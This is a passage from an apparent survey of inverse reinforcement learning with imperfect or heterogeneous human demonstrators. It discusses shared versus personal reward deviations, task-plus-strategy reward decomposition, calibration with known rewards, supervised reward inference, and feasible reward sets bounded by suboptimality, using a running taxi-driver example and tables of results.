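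Adding demonstrators reduces only the error from independent personal deviations. If these have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.22 for five drivers and 0.05 for a hundred. A deviation of 0.5 that all the drivers share stays at 0.5 however many there are. Drivers who learned from the same instructor, for example, may share a mistake about tolls. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found a taste for familiar text among raters, and adding more raters with that taste would not average it out.

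A different penalty would change which kind of average θ is, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Penalising the absolute size of the deviations makes θ the median internal weight, which is 0.9 in the top row of the table. One eccentric driver affects the median less than the mean, but the median is still 1.5 when everyone overvalues the feature by 0.5.

The order of updates in the gridworld experiment tends to have the same effect as the penalty. Once the updates to θ settle, the sum of β_i·g_i is zero. If the deviations start at zero, their first adjustments are proportional to β_i·g_i, so they also sum to zero. The learner therefore begins by separating the demonstrators from one another and leaves any error they share in θ.

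Unknown precision adds another ambiguity. Halving θ and every ε_i while doubling every β_i leaves the choices unchanged but cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. The learner therefore needs a fixed scale, because otherwise minimising the penalty will keep shrinking the rewards and raising the precisions. A driver with u_i = (2, 1) for two features weights them 2:1 whatever the precision, so differences in this ratio between drivers are evidence that their internal rewards differ, though not of which driver has the right ratio.

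Transport economists have met this problem in models of how people choose a route or mode of travel. Some let precision and tastes vary separately from person to person, and found that their models predicted better. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that the improvement came from more flexible distributions, and call attempts to separate precision from tastes "misguided". They allow that measurements other than the choices themselves could separate them. A calibration phase like the one Ghosal and colleagues used would be one source of such measurements.

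A learner that knows who produced each demonstration may learn that people behave in different ways without learning which way is good. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators share one good policy and one bad policy, and that demonstrator i follows the good one with probability α_i and the bad one otherwise. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" and replacing each α_i with 1 − α_i leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check a few labels. They used five checks in their main experiments, but one worked about as well.

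With that help, the method did well on simulated robots. When the six demonstrators' share of good behaviour ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, it scored 6,085 with a four-legged robot, while the best competing method that used the same mixed data scored 1,744. But the model assumes that all the demonstrators share the same bad policy, so it does not fit three drivers who each depart from the firm's reward in a different direction.

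Kim and colleagues object more generally that maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, so they use declared limits on error instead.

### Task rewards and strategy rewards

Roboticists arrived at nearly the same equation from a more optimistic starting point. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, consider experts who all perform a task well but in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others wait for the opponent's mistake. Their method, MSRD, represents the reward behind strategy i as

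R_i = R₀ + α_i·S_i

where R₀ is the shared task reward, S_i is the strategy reward, and α_i is a weight that the designer sets. The term α_i·S_i plays the part of ε_i.

Separate neural networks represent R₀ and each S_i. MSRD trains them with adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which a policy is trained to imitate the demonstrations while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The reward is part of this second network, so training raises the reward for behaviour that looks like the demonstrations. A penalty on the size of S_i favours solutions in which R₀ captures what the strategies have in common.

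Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 20 strategies, and on Hopper, with one strategy that hopped and one that crawled. On new runs of varying quality, the correlation between the inferred task reward and the true one was 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for Hopper. AIRL, which fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations, reached 0.51 and 0.89.

The pole example shows why the split can work so well. Some strategies held the pole slightly to the left and others slightly to the right, and the inferred task reward peaked when it was nearly upright. The strategy rewards captured real differences, since 16 of the 20 were highest on their own strategy's run. If every strategy had leaned left, the task reward would probably have peaked to the left too.

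Ten people then guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After half an hour of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls, and with its best stroke it returned 90 per cent successfully. The inferred task reward averaged 1.48 for successful returns and 1.28 for copies of those movements that the researchers had altered to make the return fail. This is good evidence that the method can learn a goal from real people with different styles. But the researchers told the participants which stroke to play and kept only successful returns, so the demonstrators had little opportunity to disagree about the goal.

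MSRD requires a label for the strategy behind each demonstration. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) removes that requirement and keeps the shared task reward. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) keeps the labels but drops MSRD's assumption that the demonstrators perform well.

Their method, REPRESENT, learns an initial reward and policy for each strategy. Like LERP, it adds random actions to the policy, but it fits a smooth curve to the resulting fall in estimated return. It then trains a shared task reward and the strategy rewards so that the task reward and each strategy reward together add up to the return on the curve. As in MSRD, a penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, while another term encourages them to differ from one another.

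In three simulated tasks, the task reward inferred by REPRESENT had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.999 with the true reward. The best alternative reached 0.65 in Hopper and 0.82 in HalfCheetah, a running task. In the third task, balancing a double pendulum, all the alternatives had negative average correlations. Xue and colleagues also trained policies on the inferred rewards and measured how much environment reward those policies earned.

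| Task | Average demonstration | Task reward only | Task plus strategy 1 | Task plus strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,692 | 1,316 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,930 | 3,861 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 9,351 | 9,351 | 9,350 |

The policies trained on the task reward clearly beat the demonstrations. But in Hopper, adding the second strategy's reward produced a much better policy than the task reward alone. If the method had fully separated the task from each demonstrator's style, adding a stylistic preference should not have helped the policy earn more environment reward. Either the strategy reward contained part of the task, or the combined reward was easier to learn from. Removing the penalty on strategy rewards raised the task policy's score in Hopper from 1,692 to 1,785 but made both combined policies worse.

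The demonstrators also suited the method. Xue and colleagues trained them on the true reward plus a bonus for behaving distinctively, and stopped training early, so every demonstrator pursued the right goal but had its own style and too little practice. A demonstrator with a fixed mistake poses a harder problem, as the earlier LERP example showed.

A smaller test used demonstrations by people, who moved a kettle in a simulated kitchen by pushing either its body or its handle. On a scale where zero is perfect, the two sets of demonstrations averaged −123 and −174, and the policy trained on REPRESENT's task reward scored −106. The two groups again had the same goal. Xue and colleagues tested at most three labelled strategies, all in simulation.

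### Style and disagreement about the goal

The equation r_i = r + ε_i can describe either a harmless style or a different goal. The difference is how much environment reward the person gives up because of ε_i. Suppose the best route is worth 10 to the taxi firm and another is worth 9.9. A driver who adds a personal bonus of 0.5 to the second route will take it, and the firm loses 0.1. If the second route is worth only 6 and the bonus is 5, the driver will still take it, but the firm loses 4.

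MSRD assumes that demonstrators all put the task first and differ only in harmless ways, so the reward they share is likely to describe the task. When people disagree about the goal, the shared reward may be a compromise that nobody wants. If half the drivers give scenery a weight of +1 and the other half −1, the shared weight is zero and the learner infers that scenery doesn't matter. If 60 per cent give it +1 and 40 per cent −1, the shared weight is 0.2, and a machine that follows it will choose the more scenic of two otherwise equal routes, against the wishes of 40 per cent of the drivers. IRL can't settle whether such an average is a fair target, because that depends on how people's preferences should be combined.

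Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal deviations in people's choices between answers from language models. Their model combines a set of weights shared by everyone with a penalised adjustment for each person. They first tried it on 60 simulated users with strongly conflicting tastes. A single shared reward predicted 52 per cent of the users' choices, barely better than guessing, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91 per cent.

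The result was very different for real people's choices, where removing the personal adjustments changed prediction accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues measured this on 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. The adjustments also brought no reliable benefit in PRISM, a second collection with far fewer comparisons per person. The shared reward alone predicted choices better than the reward model the researchers had started from, including choices by people left out of its training data.

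When the researchers planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so there was enough personal data to reveal some differences. But real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or may depend on the subject of the conversation in ways that a fixed adjustment can't represent. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own tastes.

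This gives a designer trying to recover the environment's reward a reason to be cautious about IRLEED's central step. If the estimated deviations don't improve predictions of new choices, the model is in effect fitting one reward to everyone. That reward can predict people's choices well and still contain every error they share.

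## Gathering evidence beyond the demonstrations

If every driver overvalues the river road by the same amount, recording more trips or more drivers won't reveal the error. A designer who wants to measure it can instead give people tasks whose reward is already known, ask them about anything their demonstrations left unclear, or watch how their behaviour changes with experience. These methods can sometimes reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, whereas a hand-written model of bias works only if someone has guessed roughly the right bias.

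### Tasks with a known reward

When the designer knows the reward and the demonstrator is trying to earn it, any departure from the best behaviour must come from the demonstrator. Suppose a taxi firm tells a driver what roads A and B are worth on one job, and works out from his choices that he overvalues B by 0.5. On a new job, his choices imply that B is worth 0.3 more than A. The firm subtracts 0.5 and concludes that A is worth 0.2 more than B.

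Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards to fit a single number, β. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues use known rewards to learn what a person believes about the effects of their actions. A record of behaviour shows where each action took the person, but not where they expected it to take them, so Reddy and colleagues infer these beliefs from the person's choices. They assume the person follows the Boltzmann model and computes action values in the usual way, but with a private transition rule T. Each task i has its own known reward and action values Qᵢ, but all tasks share one T. The algorithm searches for the T and Qᵢ that make the observed actions most likely, with a penalty for any difference between Qᵢ and the values that T implies.

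One task is not enough. If the person always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain any action by assuming the person thought it led straight there. A second target rules out this explanation, because the person would have to believe that the same action leads to two different places.

Reddy and colleagues simulated users on a seven-by-seven grid whose direction buttons did not do what the users thought. Estimates of the users' beliefs improved with more training targets. A method that tried to infer the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

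Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this estimate of the players' beliefs to convert each key press into the movement the player seemed to intend. With this assistance, players landed more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). The estimated beliefs were evidently useful, but the study did not test whether they improved reward inference, and the players' actual beliefs are unknown. Slow reactions could also make people play as if the game were slower. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have helped regardless of what the players believed.

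### Learning how someone plans

False beliefs are only one source of error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's entire method of planning, including any faults. They treated a planner as a function that takes a description of the world and a reward, and returns a policy. To learn this function, they used a value iteration network, a neural network that performs ten approximate Bellman updates with adjustable weights.

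If the reward is known, the network can learn how the demonstrator plans by adjusting its weights until it reproduces the demonstrator's policy. Once the weights are right, adjusting the reward until the network reproduces a new policy shows which reward the demonstrator was planning for.

Shah and colleagues combined these steps in two algorithms:

- **With known rewards.** Train the network on tasks whose rewards are known, freeze its weights, and then infer the rewards of the other tasks.
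- **Without known rewards.** Assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Train the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, use it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjust the weights and the rewards together.

The second algorithm has to start from an optimal planner because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. If the planner could be any function, every reward would fit the behaviour.

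The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares and 12 simulated demonstrators. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one Naive about temptation and the other Sophisticated. Another looked only a few steps ahead. One overestimated the chance that an action would have its most likely outcome, and one underestimated it. The other six were copies of these that also made random errors. The table gives the reward earned by a machine that planned perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

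| Learner's planner | Demonstrators without random errors | Demonstrators with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies an optimal planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that copies a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network trained with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network trained without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation with no network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

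Learning the planner gave the best average scores and helped most with the two hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For them, the score averaged 76 when the learner assumed the Boltzmann model and 99 when it learned the planner from known rewards. But for demonstrators without random errors, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimal behaviour. An exact calculation that ignored these demonstrators' biases did better than any of the networks.

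Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximate planner's flexibility does not make up for what the approximation loses. That conclusion therefore holds for demonstrators without random errors. When demonstrators made such errors, the exact calculation did badly, presumably because it allowed for too little noise. Fitting β might have fixed that, but they did not test it.

The experiments also show that a model can predict behaviour well and still get the reward wrong. Shah and colleagues trained the planner and rewards together without the optimal starting point. For the optimal demonstrator, this version correctly predicted 72 per cent of actions on grids with the walls moved, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the starting point. But a machine that planned for its inferred rewards earned less than 3 per cent of the available reward.

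The amount of data is a practical obstacle, because no single person could supply as much as the experiments used. Each experiment used 8,000 complete policies, and the algorithm with known rewards trained on 7,000 of them.

### Mapping behaviour straight to reward

A learner with enough known rewards may not need a model of planning at all. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to take a set of demonstrations and predict the reward directly. For each training task, the network needs some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. The labelled states need not appear in the demonstrations. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward r̂ of any state s. Training minimises the average of

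(r̂(s, behaviour) − r(s))²

The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the rewards that could have led to the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method converges on this mean with unlimited data, and that maximising the mean gives the highest expected return achievable from seeing only the behaviour. This is because a policy's return is a sum of rewards, so its average return over all the possible reward functions equals its return under the average reward function.

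For example, suppose drivers in the training data often show the same mixture of routes. Road A is better by 0.2 in 80 per cent of these cases, and road B is better by 0.3 in the rest. On average, A is better by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so the machine takes A. It will be wrong a fifth of the time, but the drivers' behaviour gives no way to identify those cases.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds it. It also assumes that the labelled states cover everywhere the machine might go, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour. If B were better in 80 per cent of the new cases, the machine would still take A.

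Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. Some of the demonstrations were deliberately bad. In one set, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. In another, it reached towards the place where an object should go without picking it up. The score is 1 if the arm or object is at the goal throughout and 0 if it stays as far away as it started.

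| Task and demonstrations | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, circles around the mirror image | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Moving an object, circles around the mirror image | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Moving an object, gestures only | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Three methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume good demonstrations scored zero or less on all of these. If a demonstrator always aims at the mirror image of the goal, it performs very badly, but a learner can still infer the goal exactly if it has seen the same error alongside known goals. Random errors are harder to undo because they destroy information.

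The method needs less data for simple tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score was 0.50 for reaching but only 0.02 for moving an object. Gaps in the labelled states were also a problem, because the network sometimes predicted high rewards in places the labels did not cover, and the trained machine went there.

On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, a version of the method that took complete policies as input scored close to the maximum for all 12 demonstrators, and for each one it did at least as well as the planner trained with known rewards. This suggests that the planning network was the weak point in the earlier study, and that known rewards can correct a wide range of errors. But every demonstrator in these tests was a computer program whose rule did not change between training and use.

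### Will the same errors appear in new tasks?

All of these methods assume that people make the same errors in new tasks as in the tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different mental shortcuts for different kinds of task. Fuławka and colleagues found that people's reasons vary mainly with the structure of the problem, which also suggests that their errors may differ between tasks.

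A correction that does not carry over to a new setting can be worse than none. Suppose the taxi driver overvalued road B by 0.5 because he liked the view of the river, and the new job is at night. He can no longer see the river, so road B's lead of 0.3 in his choices may come entirely from its being the better road. If so, subtracting 0.5 would rank the worse road first.

Like the calibration of β, these methods depend on people adopting the reward they are given. Calibration would treat the driver's fondness for the view as an error, because the firm's reward gives no credit for it, and the correction would remove his tastes along with his mistakes. This works for the firm's purposes, but not for a machine that is meant to drive him home the way he prefers.

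A different problem arises if a driver ignores the assigned reward and drives the same way whatever the firm tells him to aim for. His behaviour in the training tasks then has no connection with their rewards, so Schwarzer and colleagues' network would correctly learn to disregard it and always predict the average reward of those tasks. As a result, it would learn nothing from him even on jobs where he did follow the firm's wishes.

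Known rewards are therefore most useful when a designer can make the calibration tasks resemble the real task and give people a reason to pursue the assigned reward. Both are easier when the real task is playing a video game than when it is managing daily life.

### Asking about neglected features

A demonstrator may neglect something in one demonstration and attend to it in the next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop, or cares but was too busy with the cup to show it.

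Merker and colleagues describe this with a Boltzmann model that has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ·θᵢ·fᵢ(path))

θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they give it. As with limited attention in comparisons, behaviour depends only on the product. If βᵢ is zero, any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The ASQ method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. People trying to stay away from a laptop will keep a fairly steady distance from it, but that distance will vary more if they aren't thinking about the laptop. To decide how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it. The method then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations. A language model first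 removes features unlikely to matter, so that the robot doesn't ask about every fork on the table.

The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. The learner gives the new demonstrations a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, and does the opposite for the original ones. It fits a single set of weights θ to both sets.

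The separate coefficients matter because a person who concentrates on the laptop may neglect the cup. Suppose the true weight on each feature is 1, and a person ignores the laptop in ten demonstrations, then attends only to it in three more. If the learner pools all 13 and the weights are small enough for a linear approximation, it will infer a weight of about 3/13 = 0.23 for the laptop and 10/13 = 0.77 for the cup. With information about which demonstrations are reliable for each feature, it can recover the true weight of 1 for both.

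In simulation, asking about the features that ASQ identified generally improved the reward faster than asking about random ones. The advantage was smaller for some combinations of features. When the demonstrators had neglected height above the table, the original demonstrations already led to good behaviour, because paths that did well on the other features happened to do well on this one too.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first acted out what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of older ones and measured the change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst and best test paths.

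| Guidance | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Robot acts out what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, and its result differed significantly from those of the other two conditions (p < 0.001). But the learner applied the separate coefficients only in that condition. When it applied them in all three, the differences were no longer significant. Without the separate coefficients, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from giving the learner information about what each demonstration was about.

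Merker and colleagues reply that a learner can justify this weighting only if it has told people what to attend to. That is reasonable, and some evidence suggests that people followed the request. They overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, and their demonstrations varied more on the others. When the robot only acted out what it had learned, people often misjudged which feature was the problem. However, naming the feature did not reduce their reported effort, and they liked the robot's performance as much as its explanations.

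The improvement was small, about 2 per cent of the range. The experimenters ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not the robot's ability to detect which feature to name. They had also told everyone that all four features mattered, so it remains unclear what would happen with someone who doesn't care about the laptop but steers around it out of politeness when asked to consider it.

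ASQ can also miss fixed deviations because it treats steady behaviour as a sign that the demonstrator has shown what they want. If a driver takes the river road every day because he has misjudged the tolls, his behaviour is steady, so ASQ would give no reason to ask him about the tolls.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often demonstrate a task before they have mastered it, or before they know what they like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that this can make it easier to infer their preferences, because their reactions to outcomes are evidence of what they value.

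The simplest example has two buttons. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruit is switched. Suppose the demonstrator's favourite fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and β is 2. If ε is 0.5, both buttons are equally likely to produce either fruit. An experienced demonstrator knows this and presses them at random, so the presses reveal nothing about which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

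Suppose a beginner who doesn't yet know what each button gives presses the left one, gets an apple, and now expects an apple from it every time, while valuing the untried button at zero. A beginner who likes apples will press the left button again with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or 88 per cent, while one who prefers bananas will do so 12 per cent of the time. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, a single repeated press makes it 88 per cent likely that the beginner prefers apples.

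When the buttons are reliable, the experienced demonstrator is more informative. At ε = 0, they press the right button 98 per cent of the time from the beginning, whereas a beginner's first press is always a guess. At ε = 0.4, the experienced demonstrator presses the right button only 69 per cent of the time.

To use this evidence, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator learns. For each candidate reward, Giles and Chan work out what the demonstrator would have earned on each attempt, update a simulated demonstrator with those rewards, and check how well it predicts the next attempt. In one test, they constructed four reward functions under which an experienced Boltzmann demonstrator behaves identically, so no amount of such behaviour could distinguish them. Watching a demonstrator who was still learning, with β = 5, made the true reward almost certain within 500 attempts.

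The advantage depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the beginner could be more informative at β = 2, but the experienced demonstrator was more informative at β = 10.

Ignoring the demonstrator's learning process wasted nearly all the evidence. After 181 attempts on the grid, a learner that treated a beginner as experienced gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4 per cent it started with. Treating an experienced demonstrator as a beginner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. Giles and Chan varied how much the demonstrator learned from the rewards that followed an action versus their own estimate of what would follow. For a demonstrator halfway between the two, the learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent over most of the range of assumptions about this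 balance.

Predictions for the mislabelled beginner were worst in the early attempts and improved as the beginner gained experience. If the learner will assume that people are experienced, this is a good reason to let them practise before recording them. If the learner instead models how people learn, it might be better to record the practice as well.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can be sure of learning from someone who is still discovering their own preferences. The observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards. In one example, the observer is a film service whose user is still discovering that they like thrillers.

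The first analysis assumes only that the person has "no regret", meaning that the average reward they miss per step by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by always copying their last action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total missed reward exceeds the person's by at most 1, however long the process lasts.

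An observer can't learn from demonstrations alone how good the actions are that the demonstrator doesn't take. Suppose a driver takes road A every day from the beginning. He has no regret whether A is the only decent road or all the roads are equally good, so the observer can't tell which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward. This matters when A closes and the observer has to choose between the other roads.

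If the person's behaviour settles into the Boltzmann model, the observer can learn more by inferring rewards in the usual way, from how often the person has chosen each action. With enough time, this recovers the differences in reward between all the actions if the person has tried each of them and the observer knows β. The method converges more slowly when some actions are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many states, where the observer learns the value of each action in the states the person visits often.

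An example shows how early mistakes fade. Suppose road A is better than road B by 0.2 and β is 1. For his first 100 trips, a driver wrongly believes that B is better by 0.5, and after that he knows the truth.

| Trips observed | Inferred lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.50 |
| 200 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |

The observer gets the right answer without knowing when the driver changed his mind, but only because the driver's estimates converge on the true reward, as the theorem assumes. If he kept overvaluing B, the inferred lead would stay at −0.50. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is demanding, since real people may never estimate rewards perfectly. Their results are also theoretical, and Giles and Chan tested only simulated demonstrators.

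Whether a deviation fades depends on what the person experiences. A driver who enjoys the river will keep enjoying it, so his behaviour will converge on his own internal reward instead of the firm's. A driver who overestimates how much passengers dislike tolls can correct himself only if he sometimes takes the toll road and finds out what they think of it.

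## Bounding the demonstrator's error without modelling it

A taxi firm may not know why a driver keeps taking the river road, but still know from its accounts roughly how much the habit costs. A learner can likewise work with a limit on the demonstrator's error without knowing its cause. The designer specifies a suboptimality bound b, the most environment reward the demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. The learner then keeps every reward function consistent with that bound, and these form the feasible reward set.

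Take the three options A, B and C again, with environment rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, and suppose that someone always picks B. They lose 0.2. A reward function r belongs to the feasible set if

max(r(A), r(B), r(C)) − r(B) ≤ b

With b = 0.3, the learner keeps both the true reward and an internal reward of 2.0, 2.3 and 0, under which this person loses nothing, in the set. With b = 0.1, it rules out the true reward and keeps the internal one.

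A Boltzmann learner includes a fixed deviation in the reward it infers, while the inequality limits only the size of the average loss, which is still 0.2 after 10,000 choices. The inequality can therefore accommodate a habit as easily as occasional slips with the same total loss. A limit on the deviation also gives a bound on this loss, because someone who perfectly maximises r + ε can lose at most the difference between the largest and smallest ε at each step.

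Tolerating an error does not correct it, though. At b = 0.3, the set contains rewards that put A first, rewards that put B first, and some that put C ahead by 0.3.

### Occupancy measures

For tasks with many steps, Kim and colleagues describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state. Later steps count for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ)·Σₜ γ^t·P(state s and action a at step t)

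At γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. For a single repeated choice, the occupancy measure is the share of choices each option gets. Weighting the environment rewards by the earlier Boltzmann demonstrator's shares gives an average of 1.78, a loss of 0.22.

The same sum works for any policy. Its average reward is Σ r(s,a)·d(s,a), or r·d for short, so the bound requires r·d′ − r·d ≤ b for the occupancy measure d′ of every possible policy. That is far too many inequalities to list. Kim and colleagues instead give each state a number v(s) that satisfies, for every action,

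v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)]

Any such v(s) is at least as large as the best return available from s. Demonstrator k then needs only one further inequality, where s₀ is the starting state:

(1 − γ)·E[v(s₀)] − r·d_k ≤ b_k

The conditions on v are the same for every demonstrator, so each new demonstrator adds a single linear constraint. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible sets, and standard linear programming software can search for them.

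### Adding demonstrators

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. The intersection shrinks exactly when some reward still in it implies that the new demonstrator loses more than their declared bound. Suppose a second person always picks A, with a bound of 0.1. This rules out any reward that puts B or C ahead of A by more than 0.1. Together with the first person's bound of 0.3, it confines A's lead over B to between −0.1 and 0.3. A third person who always picks B, again with a bound of 0.3, would change nothing.

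Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action combinations. If earlier demonstrators used N combinations in total and the newcomer spends a share α of their time on others, the set shrinks whenever the newcomer's bound is below α/N. Under a reward of 1/N on each familiar combination and zero elsewhere, the earlier demonstrators are optimal but the newcomer falls short by α/N, so a bound below α/N rules that reward out. With ten familiar combinations and a newcomer who spends half their time elsewhere, a bound below 0.05 meets the test.

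*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier case in which one demonstrator is known to be optimal. If the optimal demonstrator always picks A, and a second demonstrator always picks B and loses at most 0.3 by doing so, then A's lead over B is between 0 and 0.3. Without the second demonstrator, the lead could be much larger. If the second demonstrator instead chose A and B equally often, they would lose only half the lead on average, so the lead could be as large as 0.6.

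Suboptimal demonstrators are most useful when they behave very differently from the best demonstrator but earn nearly as much reward, and they add nothing when they behave identically. They can narrow the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations, but Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this smaller set takes at least as much data in the worst case as estimating the set from the best demonstrator alone, and more when the suboptimal demonstrators take some of their actions rarely.

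### Recovering the right rewards without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. They measure the error of the joint set by its gap, the most that the truly optimal policy loses under any reward in the set. A gap of zero means that this policy is optimal under every remaining reward. They prove two guarantees, both assuming that the declared bounds do not exclude the rewards the learner is trying to find.

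The first applies when somebody behaves almost optimally. If d* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure, then

gap ≤ Σ |d(s,a) − d*(s,a)| + b

for any demonstrator, or any weighted mixture of demonstrators and their bounds. Someone who takes the best action 95 per cent of the time and one other action 5 per cent of the time is at a distance of 0.1. With a bound of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.

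The second guarantee requires the demonstrators to expose every seriously wrong reward. Let r̃ be a reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Suppose there is another reward r′ that does make the optimal policy optimal, and under which demonstrator k uses up nearly all of their allowance, losing at least b_k − δ. Suppose also that moving from r′ to r̃ helps the optimal policy more than it helps the demonstrator. The demonstrator's loss under r̃ is then the sum of three parts:

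(more than δ) + (more than 0) + (at least b_k − δ) > b_k

This breaks the demonstrator's constraint, so r̃ is not in the set. If every such r̃ breaks at least one demonstrator's constraint, the gap is at most δ. No demonstrator has to behave like the optimal policy, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

At least one demonstrator's bound must still be small. If the best and worst policies under some reward differ by no more than the smallest bound, no demonstrator can exceed their bound, so that reward stays in the set whatever they do. With every bound at 0.3, a reward of 0 for A and 0.3 for B and C would survive any number of demonstrators, although it makes the best option the worst. The gap can therefore fall below the smallest bound only if rewards can't vary that much. Otherwise, a small gap requires at least one demonstrator to earn nearly as much as the optimal policy,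 even if they earn it in a different way.

### How other methods can stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy and ranking methods can still have a large error in cases where the first guarantee makes the gap arbitrarily small. Their maximum entropy example has two options with rewards between 0 and 1. One good demonstrator takes the better option, A, 99 per cent of the time and has an error bound of 0.01. A crowd of others always takes B and has an error bound of 1, which rules out no rewards. The good demonstrator's constraint alone limits B's lead over A to about 0.01. A maximum entropy learner, however, fits one reward to everybody's choices. Even with β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the rest, about 100 of the others are enough to put B first, and B's lead approaches 1 as the crowd grows.

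In the ranking example, one person always takes A, two nearly always take B and one always takes C. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the first three people above the person who takes C. In two of these comparisons, the higher-ranked person nearly always takes B. Since the rewards must add up to 1, the best fit gives the whole reward to B. In the feasible-set method, the error bound for the person who takes A is zero, so A is optimal under every remaining reward.

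These proofs show that the failures can happen, but their examples favor the new method. A designer who knew that the crowd might be losing everything could leave it out of the maximum entropy learner's data. The ranking learner receives no comparison between the person who takes A and those who take B, and adding one would make it rank A first.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A machine needs a single policy, so a further rule must pick one from the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing rules into three kinds:

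- **Best case.** Take any reward in the set and hope that it is right. At b = 0.3 in the example, this could select a reward that puts C first.
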